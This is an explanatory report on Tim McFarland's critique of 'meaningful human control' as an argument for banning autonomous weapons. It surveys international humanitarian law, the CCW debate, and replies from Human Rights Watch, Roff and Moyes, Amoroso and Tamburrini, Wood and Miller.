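# Tim McFarland's critique of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

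## What is meaningful human control, and who is questioning it?

Meaningful human control (MHC) is a proposed requirement that people keep a sufficient kind and degree of control over weapons and the attacks they carry out with them. The phrase comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons, and its exact meaning is disputed. Ban advocates, the organisations and scholars who want a treaty prohibiting some or all such weapons, base part of their case on it. They include Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations active since 2012. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar who first trained as an engineer, doubts that the phrase can support that case.

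### Autonomous weapons and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Enemark notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that the US government has used almost the same definition since 2012 and that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a similar one in 2021. The British government has used a stricter definition, which requires an autonomous system to be able to understand its commander's higher-level intent. Few if any of the weapons in service when British officials wrote that definition would have met it, so they treated autonomous weapons as a future development, although armies already own weapons that meet the American definition.

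One example is the SMArt 155, a German artillery munition. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, describes how munitions of this type work. A commander chooses a target area shortly before launch. The weapon's sensors then search that area for objects that match a stored description, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon homes in on the first match and detonates. The commander decides where and when the weapon searches but has no further say over which object it hits. Article 36 used the munition to show that existing weapons already raised the question of control, though it did not count the munition as "fully autonomous" and thought nobody had yet deployed a weapon that was.

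Much of the debate classifies weapons by the human's role. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack. A human *on the loop* supervises and can stop an attack, and a human *out of the loop* can do neither once the weapon is active. The commander of a SMArt 155 is out of the loop after launch.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons. The most important text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. McFarland used it as the legal frame for his analysis in his 2020 book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, when it bound 174 states. Some of its articles also restate customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States. Three duties matter for this debate.

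Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former. The Protocol also forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Like military vehicles, tractors, lorries and school buses have warm engines, as Article 36 pointed out, so any of them could fit a sensor-driven weapon's stored description of a target. Better sensors would solve only part of this problem, because the same building or vehicle may be a lawful target one day and a protected civilian object the next.

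Even when the target is lawful, proportionality requires that the civilian harm an attacker expects not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to weigh them case by case.

The last duty is to take precautions in attack, under Article 57 of the Protocol. McFarland summarised it in a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), whose title reflects his view that software can be a means of human control. Attackers must do everything feasible to ensure that they strike only legal targets and choose the means and methods that minimise expected civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances or information change. This last requirement is difficult to meet with a weapon that its operator cannot recall. The war crimes tribunal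 for the former Yugoslavia treated Article 57 as customary law in a 2000 judgment, although some scholars think parts of it go beyond customary law.

All three duties fall on people. In 2020, Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, including McFarland, observed that these duties are simple enough to apply when a soldier uses a bayonet. When the soldier relies on a complex machine, compliance depends on how confident the soldier can be that the machine will behave as expected in those circumstances. The law has never prescribed a level of confidence, and much of the argument over human control is about how to fill that gap.

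### Why the wording matters in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. Informal expert meetings began there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work on possible rules. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that formal discussion stayed within these expert groups for most of the next decade. It also reports growing dissatisfaction with the process.

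The CCW works by consensus, so a state that is developing autonomous weapons can hold up a rule against them by declining to agree. This makes it important to find language that governments with opposed interests can all accept. A clear text cannot be adopted if three major military powers reject it, but a looser one may at least keep everyone talking. The history of the term "meaningful human control" is hard to understand without this background.

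### How Article 36 introduced the phrase

Supporters and opponents of autonomy had both spoken of "human control" over weapons for years. An organisation called Article 36 added the word "meaningful", according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Article 36 shares its name with the article of the First Additional Protocol that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The organisation had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012 and helped found the campaign against them.

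The background was a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had taken a different position two years earlier, in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. The note described an aircraft that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from this to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data. It said this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of IHL and respected the rules of engagement.

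Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, set the promise against the doctrine and asked what the promise was worth. Somebody always sets *some* parameters for a weapon's mission, the organisation argued, so a bare commitment to human control excludes almost nothing. It therefore asked for meaningful control, and for control over each individual attack. It gave three minimum requirements:

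- **Information:** the operator and those planning the attack know enough about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The phrase "individual attacks" limits how much a single human decision can cover. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon goes on to further attacks that each require fresh and timely thought about target, context and effects.

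Article 36 based these requirements on a claim about the law itself. The ministry had described distinction and proportionality as problems that would be hard for a machine to solve. Article 36 replied that they are not the kind of problem that has a solution, because nobody can say in general how much civilian harm is excessive, and the law gets its force from people who make that moral judgment and choose to comply when they could do otherwise. This argument may be persuasive about proportionality but less so about other tasks. Recognising a tank in an empty desert is much closer to an engineering problem, and the doctrine note had made a similar point about uncluttered environments.

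Article 36 also called for an international treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The British government had already declined to seek one in March 2013, when the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt said in answer to a question that existing IHL was sufficient and that the government had no plans to call for an international ban. He also said that the government remained "firmly committed" to effective control of such weapons.

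That reply explains much of the phrase's appeal. A government that saw no need for a ban had publicly accepted the need for control more than once. Article 36 built on this in its memorandum for delegates to the CCW meeting of November 2013. It predicted that states were unlikely to defend releasing weapons without any human control. It also argued that having a person in the loop would not be enough, since that person might simply press a fire button every time a light came on, knowing nothing else. It then asked states to explain what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks, starting with the weapons already in their arsenals. A diplomat whose government opposed any new treaty could join that discussion without conceding anything.

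At the CCW's expert meeting in May 2014, many states welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion, UNIDIR reported, while others wanted further work on it. UNIDIR explained that the phrase gave governments and publics a common language whatever their technical knowledge, and let them discuss the issue without predicting how robotics would develop. It also said that the stated policies of Britain and the United States already accepted some of the underlying idea. The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither country's policy amounts to an endorsement of Article 36's requirement, and the US design rule concerns judgment, whereas Article 36 had asked for control. Article 36 (2016) itself presented the concept's breadth as an advantage, describing human control as a starting point "arguably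 more open to engagement from diverse stakeholders" who expected different things from autonomous weapons.

UNIDIR saw early that this breadth was a problem. Speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one delegation might mean control over a weapon system, another control over its targeting functions and a third control over each strike. UNIDIR still thought a precise definition might be unnecessary, since the law of war already contains terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", that its treaties leave undefined. One of the main disagreements between the concept's defenders and its critics is whether that comparison holds.

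In practice the phrase was doing two jobs. For many diplomats it was a topic heading. For ban advocates it was also a premise, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Every attack must be under meaningful human control.
2. Attacks by autonomous weapons are not, or cannot be, under such control.
3. States should therefore prohibit autonomous weapons.

In its April 2013 paper, Article 36 explicitly linked an obligation of control to an "attendant prohibition" on fully autonomous systems incompatible with it. A government can accept the first step and still reject the third if it denies the second or interprets "meaningful" in a way that permits some autonomous weapons. Most of the disagreement described in the rest of this report is about the second step or the interpretation of "meaningful".

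### Tim McFarland and the 2021 chapter

McFarland came to the subject from engineering. His earliest listed publications, from 1995, compare methods for controlling a robot arm. According to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Tim McFarland*, he holds degrees in engineering and economics and has worked in various information technology roles and in the international humanitarian law (IHL) department of the Australian Red Cross. He later completed a law degree, then a doctorate at Melbourne Law School on the status of autonomous weapons under IHL. He went on to hold research posts in a University of New South Wales group based at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, and at the University of Queensland's law school. His engineering background shows in his work, which tends to explain how a control system functions before considering how the law applies to it.

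McFarland's 2020 Cambridge book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, grew out of his doctorate. In it he examines what special requirements or limits, if any, existing IHL places on developing, acquiring and using autonomous weapons. He limits the book to international armed conflicts and to autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. He leaves aside proposals for new law and mostly excludes human rights law, ethics and strategy. His main conclusion, quoted in Westphal's review of the book, is that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of these weapons.

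McFarland calls the book "deliberately neutral" on whether states should take that path, and says that such a decision must rest on considerations far broader than IHL. His legal analysis still affects the case for a ban. If existing law contains no general barrier, ban advocates cannot say that a treaty would merely write down what the law already forbids, and they need some other ground. The US Air Force's research office and the Australian Research Council were among the funders, and McFarland states in the acknowledgements that the opinions are his own. The funding has no bearing on whether the legal analysis is right.

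The chapter at the centre of this report, "Understanding AI and Autonomy: Problematizing the Meaningful Human Control Argument against Killer Robots", came out a year later. McFarland wrote it with Jai Galliott, who directed the research group in Canberra and had published surveys of the legal and ethical issues with him in 2016. As the title indicates, they dispute the use of meaningful human control as an argument against autonomous weapons. They connect this dispute to the prior question of how artificial intelligence and autonomy should be understood.

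The chapter appeared in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an Oxford University Press volume that Galliott edited with the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh and the law professor Jens David Ohlin. In its description of the book, the publisher complains that the public has had a "heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots" and promises to restore some balance. The chapter is third in the opening part, "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", next to MacIntosh's moral defence of using the weapons and a chapter on the humanitarian case for building minimal ethical limits into them, which Galliott also co-wrote. This volume is more partisan than the neutral book of the year before. But an author can think one argument for a ban is bad without wanting the weapons, and the chapter's placement is better evidence of the editors' view of it than of McFarland's.

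The editors did not dismiss human control either. The volume's last part, "Developing Meaningful Human Control", has four chapters, including one on the human role in designing and deploying autonomous weapons and another, co-written by Galliott, on a regional framework for limiting unintended or escalatory encounters between such systems.

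## Is a weapon that selects its own targets still under human control?

McFarland argues that a weapon that selects its own targets is still under human control. If he is right, people would control an autonomous weapon's attacks much as they control any others, which casts doubt on the second step of the ban advocates' argument. He makes the case most compactly in "Autonomous weapons and human control", a blog post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on 18 July 2018. Its central passage is headed "autonomous control is human control".

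### Software as a means of control

McFarland argues in the ICRC post that people exercise control over such a weapon through its software, whether or not anyone can watch the weapon or step in while it operates. The weapon's control system, a specialised computer, processes information from sensors, operators and perhaps other machines, and sends instructions to the weapon. People wrote its software, so it contains a decision process that people defined, although a soldier in the same position might have reasoned differently. Barring malfunctions, that software determines whether and when the weapon starts an attack and how it responds when its surroundings change.

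He therefore objects to talk of "delegating" decisions about force to a machine. He sees the computer as the instrument through which people control the weapon, not as a replacement for the operator. In his view, an army that chooses an autonomous weapon over a manual one is choosing between two kinds of human decision, one made "live" during the attack and one specified earlier as a process that a machine then executes. McFarland accepts that such a weapon "selects" targets in a strictly technical sense, but thinks the word is misleading in discussions about control.

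McFarland accepts that autonomy can change what the operator decides. The operator may still choose each target, or may make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on the software to apply them to individual targets. His book's third chapter, *Understanding Weapon Autonomy* (2020), similarly describes autonomy as altering the relationship between a machine and its operator without severing it.

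McFarland had put this more strongly two years before the post. In a 2016 article on the factors that shape the legal implications of autonomous military systems, he wrote that autonomy transfers control from traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the systems. The two statements are consistent if "human control" means control by any human. On that reading, people keep all of the control, but some of it moves from the soldier in the field to the developer.

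The 2016 wording is more useful because it shows where the difficulty lies. Some human control is nearly always present, which is why Article 36 asked for *meaningful* control. Even a landmine's pressure plate carries out a process that a person specified in advance. By McFarland's reasoning the mine is under human control, which is true in a sense but does not settle whether the control is sufficient. It also matters who has control. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who finished the software years before the war will not usually be one of them.

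### Who settles what when a Harpy flies

Harpy is a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. The missile stays in the air over an area until it finds an air-defence radar to strike. Saxon (2016), in the Leiden doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, notes that the last human decision is to launch it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, named Harpy in 2013 as a weapon already in use that had a degree of autonomy and lethality.

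The manufacturer has given conflicting accounts. It told Saxon in June 2015 that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, and that current systems have no loitering mode. Its promotional material described a missile that "operates autonomously", loiters for many hours and attacks radars that are emitting, with several missiles suppressing the radars across a wide area. If the promotional material is accurate, the decisions divide up roughly like this:

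| Who or what | When | What is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | During development, perhaps years before the attack | Which signals count as a target, how the missile searches, what it does on finding a match |
| Commander | Before launch | Whether to attack at all, with how many missiles, over which area and at what time |
| The missile's software | During the flight, which may last hours | Which emitting radar the missile strikes, and at what moment |

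The enemy also affects which target the missile strikes, because a radar crew that switches on its equipment inside the search area supplies the last fact the software needs. If the crew has parked next to a clinic since the commander last saw an image of the area, the missile may strike next to the clinic, and nobody on the attacking side will have considered that particular strike.

McFarland's description fits this case well, because the missile never acquires aims of its own. The commander has decided to destroy whatever radars emit in a given area over the next few hours, which is a policy-like decision in McFarland's sense. If the area is a desert with a few isolated air-defence batteries, the commander can know nearly everything that matters at launch, but that isn't possible over a city. On McFarland's account, people control the missile equally in both cases, so the claim that autonomous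 control is human control is not enough to distinguish the careful launch from the reckless one.

Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends autonomous weapons on grounds similar to McFarland's, accepts this consequence. Wood argues that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using that control in a criminally negligent way. This use of "meaningful control" is coherent. It also means that most of what ban advocates worry about would count as negligence instead of loss of control, and they would still want a rule against it.

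### Weapons that learn

The argument is easiest to accept when the weapon follows rules its developers wrote. A reader who commented on the ICRC post asked what happens when the machine can learn. The reader wrote that the programmers have control until the machine learns something, but that it is hard to see how they could anticipate what it will learn.

A reply in the same thread accepted much of this. It said developers would have to limit the range of behaviour the weapon could learn, and test the learning software like any other program to make sure it produced nothing undesired. It left open whether developers must foresee every change in behaviour or only ensure that the behaviour stays within acceptable limits. It also left open whether lawyers must review the weapon each time it learns something significant, or should review the learning process itself. It conceded that the answers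 could change the debate.

The timing of the learning makes a large difference. Developers can train a system on data, stop the training, test the result and field that fixed version. Or they can let the system keep adjusting itself during operations, in which case it may behave differently from the version they tested. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field from his defence, because he treats ultimate human control over the program as a crucial assumption.

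McFarland's premise is somewhat harder to defend even when training stops before deployment. Engineers who train a neural network to recognise vehicles write the training procedure and choose the examples, but nobody writes the rule that the finished network applies, and often nobody can state it. McFarland's post covers this case by counting software that describes a way of learning as human-written software that determines behaviour, but "human-specified decision process" is then a loose description. Developers have to test such a weapon to be confident in it, because knowing who wrote the code reveals little about what the network will do with an unfamiliar object.

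Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which answers sixteen arguments against a ban, denies that control at the design and deployment stages is meaningful, because the weapon may still behave unpredictably. Parts of a large program may interact in ways nobody tested, the report argues, and learning adds further uncertainty. It concludes that "human control is not meaningful if there is unpredictability". That standard is too strict. Artillery shells scatter and bombs fail to explode, but few people would say that a gunner therefore lacks control of the gun.

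Miller (2025), a philosopher who works on collective responsibility, offers a better reply. Control is a matter of degree, so unpredictability can reduce human control without eliminating it. The objection then has to be that people have some control over a learning weapon, but too little to be morally acceptable. That depends on the weapon and the setting. Miller considers, among other things, whether the weapon can update itself during a mission, how much force it carries, how far it can travel, how good its sensor data are and how close civilians are. A drone with a small payload that flies a few kilometres over trenches, long after the civilians have left, does fairly well by these criteria. More controversially, Miller also counts what is at stake in the war, such as a genuine threat to a nation's existence.

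This answer defends McFarland against the claim that learning abolishes human control, but it does not fully support his view. Miller also describes what he calls machine control. A system has it if it causes a weapon to act, uses data to inform what it does, selects among options according to circumstances, corrects itself through feedback and acts with some independence of other controllers. One of his examples is a weapon that fires at an armed figure on two legs, but only if no unarmed figure is close by. An autonomous weapon's control system could meet all these conditions. It would then count as a controller in its own right, whereas McFarland sees it only as an instrument.

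Some of this disagreement is about words, since neither writer thinks a machine can bear moral responsibility, but it has a practical consequence. If machines can hold a share of control, human control can shrink as theirs grows, and a person could end up with very little control even though people wrote all the code. Miller concludes that states should prohibit weapons that leave the human out of the loop, but that some weapons with a human on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

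### The programmer's rule and the commander's judgement

In another comment under the ICRC post, a reader raised a problem that would remain even if every weapon were perfectly predictable. A programmer decides how the software will work in general, and the weapon later classes a particular object as a military objective. The reader doubted that the programmer's decision "maps onto" that later assessment.

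Human Rights Watch had made the same point about proportionality in 2016. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions when it happens, so neither the designer nor the person who deploys the weapon can judge it. A commander who tried to do so at deployment would be relying on the manufacturer's predictions of how the weapon would perform in a future attack. The organisation concluded that deciding to deploy a fully autonomous weapon is not equivalent to deciding to attack. Saxon worried that as weapons get faster and operate in swarms, humans would become "programmers of the law" at best, which he thought a poor substitute for people who reason about the law as they apply it.

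The objection is plainly right about programmers, since whoever defined "enemy radar" for a missile like Harpy did not weigh the expected harm to a clinic against the military value of one battery. But McFarland's argument doesn't require that, because the commander can weigh the harm at launch if the missile's search area is small enough and its search time short enough to know what it might hit.

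Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control belongs in the policy loop. His example is an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer or a tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still in the field. Soldiers already use anti-tank mines and long-range artillery this way, taking precautions beforehand.

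Whether a person has decided to attack depends largely on what counts as one attack. Wood points out that in IHL an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort rather than a single strike. On that reading, launching several Harpies against the radars of one air-defence network could be a single decision to attack. If the strike on each radar is a separate attack, Human Rights Watch is right that nobody has decided on any of them.

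In a statement to the Geneva talks in May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) left more room for agreement. It accepted that absolute human control is unnecessary, but said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", and that the value of pre-set parameters depends on how far ahead somebody sets them. The value of a kill switch similarly depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Wood would reply that a longer gap calls for more extensive precautions but never rules out control in principle.

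Once both sides allow some time between the last human decision and the strike, they are arguing about how long it may be. A fixed limit would be a poor answer, because more can change in a crowded street in five minutes than on an empty stretch of sea in five hours. Human Rights Watch partly supports this reading, since it wants control at the time of attack on the grounds that the environment may be complex and change rapidly.

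But it would not accept the permissive conclusion. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, and armies then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Wood's argument does not address this worry, because he explicitly assumes that the people who deploy autonomous weapons act in good faith. The cluster munitions record is a strong reason to doubt that states will use an autonomous weapon only in settings where a commander can foresee its effects. It has less bearing on whether a commander who keeps to those settings is in control.

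### Can software exercise the judgement the law demands?

The last objection concerns the machine's abilities. In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that reason and judgement are so hard to program that fully autonomous weapons probably could not reliably comply with IHL. To tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, an attacker may have to interpret tone of voice, facial expression or posture. Proportionality is usually judged by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and no programmer could list every possible situation in advance.

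This was partly a forecast about technology, and only some of it has held up. Engineers can now train models on examples instead of writing a rule for every expression or situation, and current models can interpret speech, images and unfamiliar situations that no programmer described to them. This is far from showing that a weapon can recognise a surrender through smoke when the other side is trying to deceive it, but the difficulty of writing judgement into code is no longer a good reason to think the task impossible.

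Human Rights Watch has since adjusted its wording. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons used against protesters would lack human judgement and "could not be pre-programmed or trained to address every situation", where "or trained" extends the claim to machine learning. The report expects similar difficulties with IHL in armed conflict, and still considers it unlikely that a machine could ever interpret contextual information about people as well as a person does. But it qualifies one claim about misreading threats with "at least at this point", and adds that objections based on human dignity would remain even if the technology overcame its difficulties in assessing targets.

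Miller's version of the objection depends less on the state of engineering. He argues that moral properties such as innocence do not reduce to physical ones, so a machine can only follow physical stand-ins for them, such as the colour of a uniform or the presence of a weapon. A system that learns may get better at tracking the stand-ins without acquiring any moral discernment. He also thinks it likely that no set of stand-ins will ever match the judgements of a competent and responsible commander. That last claim is also a prediction, and a philosophical argument about what moral properties are cannot establish how often a machine's outputs will agree with a good commander's judgements.

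McFarland would reply to all of these versions that the weapon does not have to judge anything. The duties bind the human attacker, who must decide whether relying on the weapon in these circumstances will satisfy them. He wrote in the ICRC post that sometimes it will, and that in other cases the law may require a good deal of direct human involvement. He later developed this idea into a legal test. He also finds no rule of IHL that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes these words as an example of the more permissive view.

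The reply works for a radar in the desert, where the commander can do the weighing beforehand and the missile only has to find the signal. It does not help an army that wants to send a weapon among civilians to decide who is a fighter, because the commander cannot make that judgement in advance and would be relying on the machine to make it. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026), Human Rights Watch describes its concern as the consequences of "removing meaningful human control from decisions about the use of force". Even a weapon that selected its targets very well could raise that concern if no person had considered whether to use force against the people it struck.

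## Is the concept too vague to support a ban?

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, as people sympathetic to the idea admit. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, wrote that the concept had won broad support without agreement among its supporters on what it meant, as often happens in politics. Boutin and Woodcock, in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), want the concept to support international law but call it "relatively indeterminate". Vagueness alone need not defeat an argument, but McFarland's reasoning points to a more serious problem, which is that the phrase covers two different requirements and ban advocates need both.

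The title of the 2021 chapter indicates that it disputes the argument for a ban. McFarland's 2018 post for the ICRC, which he wrote alone, makes points that can be combined into a dilemma about that argument. He does not present them as a dilemma, so the version below is a reconstruction.

### Two requirements under one name

McFarland writes in the ICRC post that exercising meaningful human control means taking whatever measures, "whether human or technical", are needed to complete an operation as the commander intends and within all legal, ethical and other constraints. Whether that requires a person in or on the loop depends on the operation. He rejects defining the phrase as direct interaction with the weapon "for its own sake".

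He then lists arguments for human involvement that have little to do with controlling a weapon. Attacks by machines might erode the dignity of the people they strike, or offend the public conscience. Countries that can keep their own soldiers out of combat might go to war more readily. McFarland suggests that if these arguments are persuasive, states could recognise a minimum level of human involvement as a "standalone requirement" and stop conflating it with control.

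How the ban advocates' argument fares depends on which requirement they have in mind when they say that every attack needs meaningful human control and that autonomous weapons cannot provide it:

- **Control means lawful and intended results.** Almost everyone accepts that attacks need this. But whether an autonomous weapon can provide it is then a factual question about a particular weapon in a particular place, and sometimes the answer is yes. Liivoja and colleagues describe current law in the same way: combatants can rely on an autonomous weapon if they can do so consistently with their legal obligations.
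- **Control means a person's direct involvement in each attack.** Autonomous weapons now fail by definition, because they select targets without further human action. But a government that likes these weapons has no reason to grant that every attack needs such involvement. Ban advocates have to persuade it with dignity, public conscience or the risk of more wars, and the word "control" adds nothing to those arguments.

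The ban argument looks convincing when its first step uses "control" to refer to results and its second step uses it to refer to involvement. A more exact threshold for "meaningful" would not remove this equivocation.

McFarland's advice to judge the other arguments separately matters in practice because they support different rules. The dignity argument is about targeting people, so it doesn't support prohibiting a weapon that only shoots down missiles. The worry about easier wars applies equally to remotely piloted drones, whose operators choose every target, so human control would do little to relieve it. The appeal to public conscience rests on the Martens Clause, a nineteenth-century provision that the First Additional Protocol repeats. The strength of this appeal depends on what the public thinks, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself.

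McFarland's own definition weakens the dilemma because it includes *ethical* constraints. If killing a person is acceptable only when another person has decided on it, then obtaining that decision is one of the constraints on the operation, and the two requirements merge. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) combines them, giving both legal compliance and ethical concerns as grounds for human control. These grounds are compatible, just as people can defend jury trials both as a way to reach accurate verdicts and as a check on the state. But someone still has to make the ethical case. Another ICRC blog post (2018), which expressed much more concern about autonomous weapons than McFarland's, also warned that a consensus on meaningful human control might help with legal accountability without resolving the ethical questions so easily.

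### Roff and Moyes fill in the phrase

The concept's defenders have answers to this line of argument, though they were not replying to the 2021 chapter itself. An early one came from Heather Roff, a scholar of international relations, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that coined the phrase. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, told delegates in Geneva that they were fixating on the word "meaningful". The word only indicates that states still have to work out what form of control is necessary. Roff and Moyes then offered four elements as a start:

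- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context of use.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable for the outcome, to a certain standard.

An autonomous weapon could in principle have all four elements on this list. The intervention can come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. In a 2024 piece for CERL, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, Roff insisted that the concept "is not, and has never, been an argument for direct physical control".

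Each element is also a matter of degree. Roff and Moyes concede that it may be difficult to specify how much of each is sufficient, and they expect that choice to be political. An engineer can use the list to improve human control over a weapon, but not to determine whether that control is sufficient.

Roff and Moyes do set one firm limit. A weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order, and that control must be exercised at the tactical level, where commanders make legal judgements about particular attacks, rather than by a general who approves a whole campaign. They set this limit because the law itself can be reinterpreted. An army might, for example, send a weapon to hunt artillery across a whole province for two days and call this a single attack. If other states accepted the label, the commander would make only one legal judgement, at launch, knowing little about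 most of the places where the weapon might strike. Article 57 would then require fewer precautions, even though its text had not changed. They conclude that "simply asserting a need for legal compliance is not enough".

This is a better answer to McFarland than the list of elements, because he relies mainly on existing law. But Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law has no practical definition of an individual attack and leaves open how close together the targets must be and how long an attack may last. A rule requiring control over each attack has the same uncertainty unless states also limit the area and duration of an attack.

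### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), an international lawyer and a philosopher, saw the vagueness of "meaningful human control" as an advantage in negotiation. In a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, they credited the phrase with a "dialogue-facilitating constructive ambiguity" that let states discuss control without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also called the phrase a placeholder and tried to specify what it should mean.

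They derive its content from three arguments, each of which gives people a role. The law protecting civilians requires a human fail-safe who can stop a malfunctioning weapon. Criminal law requires someone a court can hold responsible. Respect for dignity requires a moral agent behind any decision to take a life. This is close to what McFarland recommended, since they argue for each reason on its own merits, but they keep "control" as the name for the three roles together.

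Adapting a scheme by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack |
| L3 | Selects targets | Approves each one before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
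| L5 | Selects and attacks targets | Nothing further after planning and activation |

By default, every weapon must operate at L1 or L2. States can agree on exceptions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call bridge rules. Each rule has an "if" part, which describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and a "then" part, which gives the required level of control.

In one of their examples, L4 is enough if a weapon is purely defensive, targets only objects, and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. The Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships against incoming missiles, meets these conditions on the open sea with no other aircraft nearby, so the operator may let it fire and only needs to be able to stop it. In a busy harbour under a flight path, the gun is still defensive, but the setting is no longer structured enough, so the exception lapses and a person must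 choose each target. The rule gives a definite answer in both places, but in the harbour there may not be time to choose a target before a missile hits. States would have to agree on another exception or accept a weaker defence.

Other cases allow less autonomy. A sentry gun that fires at people in an area without civilians could operate at L3, so that somebody can check whether a target is wounded or surrendering. Weapons that loiter, like Harpy, should normally stay at L1 or L2. L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the space and time are so narrow that the operator is effectively choosing the targets. A salvo of missiles fired at a line of tanks that the operator has already identified meets this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile does not meet it when it searches a designated "kill box" for its own targets.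 The Royal Air Force once had a version that worked only in this mode. It did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the air force urgently sought a modification that would let a person select the target.

So the concept can be made precise enough to prohibit a good deal. But McFarland could accept every definition in the table and still ask why L5 should be prohibited over an empty desert. The reply would rest on dignity and on how little anyone can predict about a weapon's behaviour in combat, which are the issues he wanted people to debate.

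The default is probably the most controversial part of the proposal. A state that wanted to use a new autonomous weapon would have to get other states to agree to an exception. Currently, under the CCW's consensus rule, the states seeking restrictions have to get everyone's agreement. Major military powers have an obvious reason to prefer the present arrangement.

### Bans in disguise

Wood shares some of McFarland's suspicion. He argues that certain definitions of meaningful human control function as "bans in disguise". If the phrase requires a person to take part in every individual attack, no autonomous weapon can qualify, so agreeing to the requirement means agreeing to a ban. A delegate who endorsed the phrase without checking its definition might not realize this. "Disguise" is a little unfair to Human Rights Watch, though, which said openly in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee the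 control it wanted.

Wood also argues that such definitions prohibit too much. Ships and vehicles already use defensive systems that intercept missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. A strict reading could also prohibit older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, if each warhead's strike counts as a separate attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions would exempt many of the defensive systems, so this objection applies to a uniform rule but not to every version of the concept.

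Wood nevertheless wants to keep the concept. He thinks all weapons should be under meaningful human control, but that this doesn't require anyone to supervise them during the attack. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Wood disagrees, using a thermostat as an example. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to his office and will fall ill if it is cold. The thermostat cannot detect this. Wood argues that if he forgets to turn it up, he has failed his colleague but is still in control of the thermostat.

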